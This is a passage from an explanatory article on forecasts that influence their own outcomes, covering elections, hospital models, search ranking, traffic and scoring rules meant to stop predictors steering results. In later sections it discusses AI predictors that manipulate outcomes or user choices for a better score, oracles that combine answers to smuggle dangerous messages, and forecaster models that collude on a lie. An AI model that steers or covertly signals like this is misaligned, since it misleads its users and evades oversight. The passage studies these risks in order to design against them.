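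Halving the uncertainty about the result would roughly double the first figure, to −1.2, because a small change in votes would then matter more. Full retraining could therefore overshoot in a close, well-polled race, but only if almost everyone on one side reacted as the players did. b is never positive in any version of this calculation, so the calculation gives the forecaster no reason to announce a certain victory.

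Evidence from real elections has the same limitation. Westwood and colleagues cite a natural experiment in which turnout in French overseas territories was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. That is a large effect, but it doesn't show which candidate gained.

On the night of the 2018 US midterms, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts, and its live forecast briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. The Republicans' odds on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds jumped by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. The mistaken forecast apparently changed the expectations of bettors and bond traders, but it came too late to have had much effect on the vote.

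In *Swaying the Public?*, Yang, Cai and colleagues tested live forecasts of the 2022 US governor elections. They recruited 1,327 people in 15 states and showed 1,020 of them a forecast for their own state before the vote. The forecasts only slightly affected people's intentions to take part, and one way of drawing the same forecast raised voting intentions more than another.

Participants also explained in their own words how such forecasts might affect voting. In 9% of the 1,059 answers, they said that seeing one's own candidate ahead could discourage voting, and in 7% they said that it could encourage it. For a candidate who was behind, the shares were 6% for discouraging and 9% for encouraging. Both differences point to weak negative feedback. But these answers are opinions and don't measure actual voting, and in another 29% participants said that they would vote regardless or decide on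 other grounds.

### Hospitals

In hospitals, a forecast affects the outcome mainly through a treatment decision, so the sign of b depends on whether doctors give more or less treatment to patients with a poor outlook. Doctors prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs to people at high risk of a heart attack, but they may reserve scarce ventilators for patients who are likely to survive.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to dying patients, because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the better outlook. Fast-growing tumours have the worse outlook but respond better to radiotherapy. The centre therefore withholds treatment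 from the patients whom it would have helped, and more of them die.

The usual accuracy check does not detect this. Medical researchers often judge a model by its *AUC*, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who survived above one who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose the two kinds of tumour are equally common and that, when everyone gets radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survive, which gives an AUC of 0.60. If withholding radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours cuts their survival to 20%, the AUC rises to 0.71.

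The model still ranks patients correctly, but it now predicts 40% survival for a group in which 20% survive. Retraining corrects the forecast to 20% but does not remove the harm. If the centre treats only patients whose predicted survival is at least 50%, this group still goes untreated and the 20% forecast comes true. If the cutoff were 30%, forecasts of 20% and 40% would both be self-confirming, 20% without treatment and 40% with it. The average slope of outcome against forecast between these two points is 1, as it is between any two fixed points.

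It helps to check a model's probabilities as well as its ranking. But Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if the probabilities are right both before and after doctors start using the model, it has made no difference to outcomes. Either it changed nobody's treatment or it changed treatment only where treatment had no effect.

Risk alerts that lead to prevention create negative feedback. Suppose 10% of patients in one group and 30% in another would normally return to hospital, and follow-up care cuts the second group's rate to 15%. The AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' return rates are now closer. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw an alert that was working. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this "beneficial self-defeating".

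Retraining such an alert can switch it off. If patients get follow-up care when their predicted risk is at least 20%, retraining lowers the second group's forecast to 15%, so their care stops and 30% return. The next model predicts 30% and care resumes. No published forecast is accurate, as with the traffic app whose users share one threshold. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict the outcome under a specified treatment. A forecast that 30% would return without follow-up care stays correct whether or not the patients receive that care.

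Their evidence comes from proofs and simulations, not patient records, and it covers only a simple case in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model adds a single yes-or-no fact about each patient. In the simulations, harmful models sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. Doctors do use prognosis to decide whom to treat. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that is expected to be futile. The simulations can't show how often such decisions make the prognosis come true.

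Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best test is to give the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. This would show whether the model helps or harms, but it would not measure b, because it compares having forecasts with not having them, rather than high forecasts with low ones.

### Search results and advertisements

The best field experiment, reported in *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024), used a browser extension to rearrange search results before users saw them. Each time one of the 85 participants searched, the extension randomly chose an arrangement, such as leaving the page unchanged, swapping two of the top three results, or hiding advertisements and shopping boxes. The change took about 40 milliseconds, too short for users to notice. Over five months the researchers collected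 45,625 usable clicks, almost all on Google.

Google's top result received 43% of clicks in its normal place and 24% when it swapped places with the second result. Swapping it with the third lowered its share by 27 percentage points. On pages with a shopping box, the top result received 66% fewer clicks when it was moved down one place and the box and any advertisements were shown than when it stayed on top and they were hidden. The researchers recruited acquaintances and other people directly, so the exact figures may not hold for all users. However, the European Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a shift of two places.

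Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use these numbers to estimate *performative power*, the largest average change in users' behaviour that a platform could cause by switching to another algorithm available to it. The measured effect is a lower bound, since the platform could make bigger changes than a swap. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that this assumes one user's clicks don't influence another's. The researchers intended the estimate for legal use. In 2017 the Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service, and the researchers estimate that, under plausible assumptions, Google could redirect about 30% of a rival site's traffic.

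Performative power differs from the slope b because it has no sign and isn't measured per unit of forecast. The two are connected if a platform sorts items by their predicted clicks. A small change in a result's forecast then affects its click rate only if the result swaps places with a neighbour, which makes the click rate jump. The measured jump for the top result is 19 points, so the average slope is above 1/2 if a forecast change of less than 38 points causes the swap, and above 1 if a change of less than 19 points does. Competing results often have similar forecasts, so slopes above 1 are plausible near a swap, even though b is zero for most small changes.

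The experiment offers some support for this, because the result in first place received the most clicks in every arrangement. An engine that sorted results only by the latest click counts would therefore have kept the swapped order, just as the newspaper in the bank-run example keeps whichever forecast it settled on. Quality still had some influence, since Google's top choice attracted more clicks in first place than the other results did there. Google's actual formula is secret, but a real engine need not get stuck like this, because researchers have developed many ways to correct click data for position.

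The jump is much smaller for advertisements. *Performative Power* (2022) cites an earlier study in which an advertisement got 0.0048 more clicks per showing in the first slot than in the second, a 21% increase on a base rate of 2.3%. If position adds the same amount for every advertisement, sorting by raw clicks can preserve a wrong order only when two advertisements' click rates in the same slot would differ by less than half a percentage point.

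### Traffic

Traffic is a standard example of negative feedback, though the evidence is mostly an argument about how drivers behave. Hardt writes that drivers "jam up the recommended route" but does not measure how much slower the route becomes.

The argument does show what determines b. When a navigation service raises its published travel time by one minute, some drivers avoid the road, and each driver who does so saves the others a little time. The slope is therefore

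b = −(drivers who leave per extra forecast minute) × (minutes saved per driver who leaves)

If 40 drivers leave and each departure saves 0.03 minutes, b is −1.2, as in the navigation example at the start. On an almost empty road, each departure might save only 0.002 minutes, and b would be −0.08. The same service could therefore overshoot at rush hour and settle quickly at night. A company could measure b by adding a minute to its published time on randomly chosen days and comparing the resulting trips, although this would misinform its users on those days.

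### When one number is not enough

In several of these settings, b differs between people. Suppose b is 0.4 for half the voters, who follow the leader, and −0.4 for the other half, who favour the underdog. A national estimate of b would be zero, but a district made up mostly of one group would show clear feedback.

Mixed groups also distort Hardt's shortcut for estimating b from successive retrained models. If b differs between cases, the shortcut gives an average weighted by the square of each case's latest change in prediction. Suppose a platform has two equally large groups of items, with b equal to 0.8 in the first and −0.4 in the second, and all predictions first change by 1. The first estimate of b is 0.2. Predictions in the second group then settle faster, so they count for less, and the next two estimates are 0.56 and 0.73. An observer might conclude that feedback was getting stronger,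 although nothing about the users had changed.

The slope can also depend on which forecasts are compared. The readmission alert has a 20% cutoff, so raising the forecast from 10% to 15% changes nothing, and the estimated slope is 0. Raising it from 15% to 30% halves the return rate from 30% to 15%, which gives −1. Raising it from 19% to 21% produces the same drop, which gives −7.5. Each estimate is correct for the forecasts compared, but none describes the whole response. Besco's result suggests that the slope may vary in elections too, where a candidate may lose support only after falling far behind.

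Feedback can also switch from negative to positive without any change in the model. A hospital that normally gives its sickest patients the most care might ration treatment during an epidemic and favour those with better prospects. A forecast that a patient will die would then make death more likely, when it previously made death less likely.

An estimate that spans such a reversal can be far from both values of b. Suppose a prediction starts at 8, the stable part of the outcome is 5, and b is 0.5 in the first round but −0.5 in the second. The prediction goes from 8 to 9 and then to 0.5. The second change divided by the first is −8.5, which looks like extremely strong negative feedback.

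Retraining can still work when feedback changes. Hardt proves that if b always stays within fixed limits between −1 and 1, two models with different starting points end up making the same predictions, whatever else changes. Those predictions may never reach a single stable value. If b repeats a weekly pattern, for example, they settle into a weekly cycle.

### Detecting feedback in a stream of data

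A developer may first want to know whether a model affects its data at all. Engineers already use software that detects *drift*, a change in the data over time, but it can't show whether the model caused the change. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) propose a test for drift caused by the model, called CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection.

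The test temporarily replaces the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern:

1. It divides the cases into groups according to one feature, such as income, and gives every case in a group the same prediction, yes or no.
2. After a fixed number of cases, it swaps the yes and no groups, and it keeps swapping them at regular intervals.
3. Within each interval, it checks whether cases that received a correct prediction became more or less common, and compares them with cases that received an incorrect one.

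If loan approvals attract more applicants of the same kind, those applicants should become more common while they are being approved and less common after the swap. An outside trend would rarely reverse at the same time.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tried the test on artificial data streams of 100,000 cases, with 50 runs for each setting. The table shows how often the test reported feedback in two sets of runs. The strength is how much each prediction changed the weight of similar cases. Weights started between 0 and 1.

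| Strength of feedback | Detected, self-defeating | Detected, only one class affected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

The test found strong feedback almost every time, but at the weakest setting it reported feedback no more often than when there was none. Across the experiments, false alarms occurred in 0 to 20% of runs, although the researchers set the statistical threshold at 1%. Suppose 10 out of 100 systems have self-defeating feedback of strength 0.001. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the test would find 5 of them and wrongly flag 9 others.

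The researchers then added artificial feedback to three real data sets. The new test detected it almost perfectly in the loan and water quality data, except when the feedback was very weak. It failed completely in the credit card data, where only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent. One conventional drift detector, when paired with a suitable model, did better than the new test at most feedback strengths, but it couldn't identify the cause. Another, which detects rising errors, missed the feedback every time because self-fulfilling predictions can make a model's errors fall.

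The test requires deliberately arbitrary predictions, which a hospital could hardly use to decide on treatment. It also works poorly once a model has reached a stable state, because the data have stopped changing by then. Unchanging data are therefore weak evidence that a model has no influence.

The test measures whether certain kinds of cases become more common, so even a correct detection doesn't give the value of b, which measures how the outcome of a given case responds to its forecast.

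Measuring b for yes-or-no events takes a lot of data even under ideal conditions. Suppose a platform randomly shows one group of users a forecast of 45% and another a forecast of 55%, and the event happens about half the time. To estimate b to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, the platform needs roughly 20,000 independent outcomes in each group, which is enough to distinguish a slope of 0.4 from one of 0.6, on opposite sides of 1/2. A large website can collect that many quickly, but a forecaster of national elections can't. The forecaster also has no separate groups to compare, because all the voters who see the forecast take part in the same election.

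## Ways to score and release forecasts that reduce steering

Few forecasters can measure b precisely, so a remedy for steering is more useful if it doesn't require knowing b. Researchers have proposed changing the score, hiding some forecasts, and making forecasters compete. A publisher can also keep the score the same and change how people respond to the forecast.

### A steeper score for yes-or-no forecasts

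Oesterheld and colleagues show that for yes-or-no events, a designer can make the error of the best-scoring report as small as they like by choosing a suitable strictly proper scoring rule.

By the condition given earlier, the error p − f(p) equals b × G′(p)/G″(p), where G(p) is the average score of an honest forecast. G′ measures how much the forecaster gains when the event becomes more likely, and G″ measures how heavily the rule punishes inaccuracy. The designer therefore needs a rule for which G′/G″ is small everywhere. An exponential curve, G(p) = e^(Kp), has a ratio of 1/K at every p. It corresponds to the rule

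score = e^(Kp) × [1 + K(y − p)]

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and higher scores are better. The error of a best report between 0 and 1 is then b/K.

For the coin with μ = 0.1, b = 0.3 and K = 30, the best report is 0.657 and heads comes up 64.7% of the time, so the error is 1 percentage point, compared with 7.5 under the Brier score. With b = −0.3, the best report is 1 point too low. The designer needs to know only an upper limit on the size of b, not its sign. If the response jumps, there is no such limit and the guarantee fails.

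The drawback is that the penalty for a small error varies greatly with the true probability. With K = 30, the penalty is about 150 times as large when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2, and over 3 million times as large at 3/4 as at 1/4. Halving the permitted error doubles K, which squares these ratios. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that an AI model trained this way may predict much worse near 1/2 than near 2/3. They also prove that every rule with a similar guarantee has this problem, because G′/G″ stays small only if G′ grows quickly relative to its own size, which makes its growth exponential.

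Under the exponential rule, the forecaster also prefers that the event happen, because G increases with p over the whole range from 0 to 1. Of the bank's three self-confirming forecasts, 0.9 would score best. Replacing p with 1 − p in the formula for G reverses the preference. Adding the two curves treats both outcomes alike and keeps the error within the same limit, but the forecaster then prefers extreme fixed points, as under the Brier score.

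### Why no rule works for three outcomes

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, even if the designer knows that feedback is weak. This is because a forecaster can shift probability between two outcomes to influence a third.

Suppose candidates A, B and C would have chances of 60%, 20% and 20% after an honest forecast. Some voters fear B, so each percentage point that the forecast moves from C to B raises A's chance by half a point and lowers B's and C's by a quarter point each. If the Brier score is the sum of the squared errors for all three candidates, the honest forecast has an expected score of 0.56. A forecast of 60%, 30% and 10% changes the true chances to 65%, 17.5% and 17.5%, and its expected score is 0.54, which is better because lower scores mean smaller errors.

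Each possible forecast can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with G as the height of a bowl above that point. Contour lines join forecasts that would score equally well if they were accurate. In the example, the forecaster starts by moving along a contour, and the response turns this into a move uphill. The score lost to a small error along the contour, relative to the score gained by moving uphill, depends on how sharply the contour bends.

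Making the bowl steeper, as the exponential rule does, doesn't help if the contours keep their shape. To deter every sideways move, the contours would have to bend sharply everywhere, which would make them tiny loops. But Oesterheld and colleagues show that some contour must run around a circle in the middle of the triangle. Such a wide loop has a gently curving stretch, and they construct a response that rewards the forecaster for moving along it. Yes-or-no forecasts avoid this problem because they lie on a line, which has no sideways direction.

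The theorem still leaves plenty of room for improvement. If L is the largest slope, the proof shows that an error of only about 0.013L, measured as a straight-line distance, is unavoidable when feedback is weak. The corresponding limit for the Brier score is 0.82L. The theorem still applies if the question is split into three yes-or-no questions and one forecaster answers all of them for a combined score, because the combined score is itself a proper score over three outcomes.

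### Penalising only the error

Boeken and colleagues remove the reward for predictability by penalising only the forecast's error, which they estimate from several outcomes that follow the same forecast. With two independent outcomes y₁ and y₂, their estimate for the Brier score reduces to

penalty = (p − y₁)(p − y₂)

The expected penalty is (p − q)², where p is the forecast and q is the true chance after publication. An accurate forecast therefore has an expected penalty of 0, the lowest possible. For the coin with b = 0.3, the steering forecast of 0.75 has an expected penalty of 0.0056.

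This works whatever the sign or strength of feedback, as long as an accurate forecast exists, and it extends to more than two outcomes. The theorem about three outcomes doesn't apply because it covers only scores based on a single outcome. All three accurate bank forecasts get an expected penalty of 0, so the score gives the predictor no reason to prefer a bank run.

The method needs at least two independent outcomes after the same forecast, so it can suit a website that shows one forecast to many users but not a national election, which happens once. Individual penalties are also noisy. If one coin flip lands heads and the other tails, the penalty is negative even for a poor forecast. Boeken and colleagues have tested their estimates only on synthetic data.

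An auditor could penalise the error without waiting for repeated outcomes. In Chan's model, an expert who fails an audit pays a fine, and the chance of failing grows with the distance between the report and the event's original probability. The table applies Chan's formula to the coin with μ = 0.1, assuming that the chance of failing equals the square of that distance and that the fine is added to the Brier score. A fine of 1 equals the worst possible Brier penalty. Chan considers only positive slopes in this formula, so the first row extends it beyond the cases Chan covers.

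| Slope b | Honest report | Best report, no fine | Fine of 1 | Fine of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.577 | 0.563 | 0.568 | 0.575 |
| 0.3 | 0.643 | 0.750 | 0.673 | 0.647 |
| 0.6 | 0.750 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.765 |

Stronger positive feedback requires larger fines. But Chan proves that no fine makes exact honesty optimal under a strictly proper score unless the event's original chance is 0, 1/2 or 1. This is because even a tiny exaggeration brings some gain from steering, while barely raising the chance of failing an audit.

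Chan proposes paying the expert the same amount whatever happens and relying on the audit alone. The expert then has nothing to gain from a predictable outcome, whatever the slope. However, the auditor has to know the event's probability, at least well enough to make larger errors riskier, and an auditor who knows it has little need for the expert. Chan acknowledges this and adds that it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm.

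The audit can also reward a forecast that becomes wrong once published. In Chan's reversion model, the audit rewards a forecast of the candidate's original 80% chance, but publishing that forecast lowers the chance to about 69%.

### Hiding some forecasts

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual oracle* is scored only on answers that nobody reads. A random device occasionally withholds an answer, and an automatic system scores that answer once the outcome is known. When people do read an answer, the oracle's reward is zero whatever happens next, so it can increase its reward only by accurately predicting what happens when nobody reads its answer.

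Suppose a company would earn 6 with no forecast, and the device withholds 5% of answers. An answer of 10.5 would come true if published, but the oracle gets no reward for that. If the answer is withheld, its squared error is 20.25, which makes the expected penalty about 1.01 per question. An answer of 6 has no penalty, so the oracle answers 6. In the 95% of cases where that answer is published, investors read it and the company earns 7.8.

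Training only on withheld forecasts removes the incentive to steer, whether feedback is positive or negative, strong or weak. It also prevents the instability of full retraining, because the outcomes used for training don't depend on the forecasts, provided that earlier published forecasts have no lasting effects. The drawback is that published forecasts are wrong by however much people's reactions change the outcome, and training never corrects this error. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network on 26 fictional companies of this kind. Its error fell to zero on withheld forecasts but not on published ones.

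Whether this error matters depends on what the forecast's users want to know. Doctors using the readmission alert want to know the risk without follow-up care, so this is the right forecast to publish. But drivers want to know how long the trip will take today. If a road takes 35 minutes when nobody sees a forecast, the navigation service would publish 35 minutes every day, drivers would avoid the road, and the trip would take 24.

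Training is also slow when few forecasts are withheld. Collecting 1,000 training outcomes takes about 20,000 questions if 5% of forecasts are withheld, and 100,000 if 1% are. Withholding half would speed up training but leave half the users without a forecast, which could be dangerous if the question concerns a patient.

The method also works only if users don't respond to a withheld answer by asking a second oracle the same question. Suppose they do, and the second oracle's answer also has a 5% chance of being withheld. If that answer is 6, people will read it in 95% of the cases in which the first oracle gets a score. The first oracle's best answer is then 0.95 × 7.8 + 0.05 × 6 = 7.71, instead of 6, the profit without a forecast. Some questions also need an experiment. For example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment even when they don't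 see the answer.

Later proposals try to get the same answer without withholding anything. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, the erasures happen only in the model the system uses for planning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking a predictor for the probability of an event on the assumption that the predictor's output is immediately deleted. But if that assumption contradicts the training data, the conditional probability is undefined, and any answer could appear valid. The paper therefore suggests having a second copy of the predictor assess whether revealing the answer might cause harm.

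Bengio and colleagues instead let their predictor account for the effects of released forecasts but keep those effects out of its training objective. If several forecasts would each come true once released, a separate layer chooses among them by explicit, audited criteria. Someone still has to write criteria that favour the safe forecast over the one that would cause a bank run.

### Making forecasters compete

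Many forecasts influence outcomes only through a decision. In these cases, the forecaster can give a *conditional forecast*, which states what would happen under each option. Once someone has chosen an option, the forecast has no further effect, so the slope of each conditional forecast is zero. Boeken and colleagues illustrate this with a pandemic in which a forecast of many infections leads to social distancing, which prevents them. There may be no accurate single forecast, but a conditional forecast of many infections without distancing and few with it can be accurate.

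But the forecaster can still mislead people about options they then reject. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Rubi Hudson considers an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. The best-scoring single forecast is exactly 70%, which leaves these patients without extra care.

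Now suppose the unit asks for the risk under both options. If the forecaster honestly answers 90% without care and 20% with it, doctors provide the care, and the forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.16. If the forecaster instead says 90% without care and 95% with it, doctors withhold the care, and the expected score improves to 0.09.

Hudson's solution is to ask two or more forecasters and reward each only for doing better than the others. Each forecaster's reward is their own score minus the others' average score, for the option the doctors choose, so the rewards always add up to zero. The doctors consider only the most favourable forecast for each option and choose the option that looks best.

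If both forecasters put the probability at 95% if care is given, each gets a result of zero. But one who switches to the honest 20% persuades the doctors to provide the care. The honest forecaster's expected Brier penalty is then 0.16 and the other's is 0.72, so the honest one wins by 0.56. If both are honest, a forecaster who switches to 95% loses by the same amount, because the doctors still see the other's 20% and provide the care. Making the outcome more predictable doesn't help either forecaster, because it lowers both penalties equally.

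Hudson proves that if all the forecasters know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the decision-maker chooses the truly preferred option and the forecasts for it are accurate. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can guarantee both results, so developers are unlikely to create the right incentive by accident. Forecasts for rejected options can still be wrong, although a rival forecaster can gain if the error is large enough.

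The method can handle many options because the decision-maker can repeatedly compare one half of the remaining options with the other, which takes 10 comparisons for 1,024 options. But each option must be specific. If a diner asks only which restaurant to choose, the forecaster can still influence which meal they order.

Hudson tested the rule in simulations with eight options, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A random neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated user favoured the options with the best forecasts. Hudson designed the training to reward predictors for influencing the user's choice. Without competition, predictors became most accurate about the chosen options. Their accuracy across all eight options improved at first, then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving early. With competition, both kinds of accuracy and the user's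 results kept improving. Replacing the logarithmic score with the Brier score, or using more than two predictors, made no major difference.

The competitors in these simulations were either identical copies of a model or the same model with different parts randomly switched off, so they disagreed only slightly. The theorem assumes that competitors agree completely about the facts. Differences in knowledge can bring steering back. Suppose both forecasters know that option X succeeds 60% of the time. Option Y succeeds 40% of the time, but only the first forecaster knows this, and the second believes the figure is 10%. If the first says 61% for Y, the person chooses Y, and their chance of success falls from 60% to 40%. The first forecaster's squared error is 0.044 and the second's is 0.09, so the first wins by about 0.05.

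Collusion is a separate risk. Two forecasters' combined score is always zero, so the score gives them no reason to collude. But if they have some other reason to want patients to go without care, telling the same lie doesn't lower their scores. The only deterrent is that either could betray the other and win by 0.56. This deterrent may be weak if the forecasters are copies of one model that make the same choice for the same reasons. With three or more forecasters, coalitions can also help deter lies. In a variant where the decision-maker averages the forecasts, the longer version of *Joint Scoring Rules* relies on the other forecasters acting together to gain from any lie that leads to the wrong choice.

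Competition can also help when a forecast affects the outcome directly, but this depends on the slope b. Suppose two forecasters report on the coin, the public sees their average, and each gets their own Brier score minus the other's. A new calculation shows that if one reports the fixed point and the other reports a number e away from it, the second loses by (1 − b)e². For a straight-line response, reporting the fixed point is therefore an equilibrium for any b below 1, including any negative value. If b is above 1, a forecaster gains by moving away from the fixed point. With b = 0.3, both report 0.643, whereas two equal traders in the prediction market described earlier each report 0.682.

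Boeken and colleagues propose giving the forecaster the same goal as the decision-maker by rewarding it for how well the decision turns out, with a smaller reward for accuracy. If the options differ in value by more than a known amount Δ, an accuracy reward of at most Δ can't make the forecaster prefer a worse option. Someone must state what the outcomes are worth, which Hudson's rule doesn't require.

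### Changing the response

A publisher can also reduce the incentive to steer by weakening people's reactions. If a forecast reaches only half the people who would react to it, and the others act as if the forecast were 50%, b is halved. For the coin with μ = 0.1, reducing b from 0.3 to 0.15 cuts the gain from steering by about 90%. For the navigation service, halving b from −1.2 to −0.6 would let full retraining converge. These effects are calculated, and the field studies described earlier did not test them because they did not vary audience size. But a restricted forecast helps fewer people, and in a financial market it gives those who see it an advantage.

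Delaying a forecast's release until after people have acted reduces b to zero. A related approach is to forecast over periods too short for people to react. Boeken and colleagues cite a 2021 project by Bracher and colleagues that made short-term Covid forecasts for Germany and Poland, expecting that new public health measures would barely affect the results. Both approaches make warnings less useful, because people need time to prevent harm.

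Publishing a rounded number or a range to weaken the response can make steering worse. Suppose the public sees the coin forecast rounded to the nearest 10%, while the predictor still gets a Brier score for its exact forecast. With b = 0.3, forecasts of 0.63 (shown as 60%) and 0.66 (shown as 70%) are both accurate. But the best-scoring forecast is 0.75, which is shown as 80% and makes heads come up 69% of the time. Its expected score is 0.2175, better than the 0.2250 that steering achieves without rounding.

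When negative feedback is strong, rounding can leave no forecast that matches its outcome. If a trip takes 60 − 1.2p minutes after a forecast of p minutes, the fixed point, where the forecast equals the outcome, is about 27 minutes. If the service rounds to the nearest 10 minutes, publishing 30 leads to a 24-minute trip, which rounds to 20. Publishing 20 leads to a 36-minute trip, which rounds to 40. No other multiple of 10 matches its rounded outcome either.

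Presenting forecasts differently may still help, since projected vote shares had no detectable effect on turnout in the voting game described earlier. That experiment tested how people reacted to the forecasts, but not whether a predictor would steer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *low-bandwidth oracle* limits answers more drastically, to a short list that people have checked in advance. This prevents an oracle from hiding advice in the digits of a profit forecast, but the oracle can still choose a listed answer because of its effect. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions for which publishing an answer doesn't change which answer is best. They also warn against combining several oracles before checking each answer. Two oracles that each choose from 32 safe messages can together send 1,024 combinations, some of which may be dangerous.

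Countermeasures that oppose the forecast's effect have the best experimental support, since laboratory housing markets converged when builders' response to expected prices lowered b to 0.71. The same approach could help with bank runs. Suppose a central bank lends more as the forecast risk rises, which lowers the slope of the bank's response by 0.25 everywhere but leaves the risk at 10% when the forecast is 10%. The slope then stays below 1, so 10% is the only accurate forecast. A predictor that maximises its Brier score no longer forecasts a certain run. Its best forecast is about 8%, according to a new calculation, and the actual risk is then about 10%.

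That result depends on how strongly the central bank acts, and too strong a countermeasure can make full retraining overshoot. In the housing markets, this would happen if builders responded more than about eight times as strongly as in the experiment's strongest setting, which would push b below −1.
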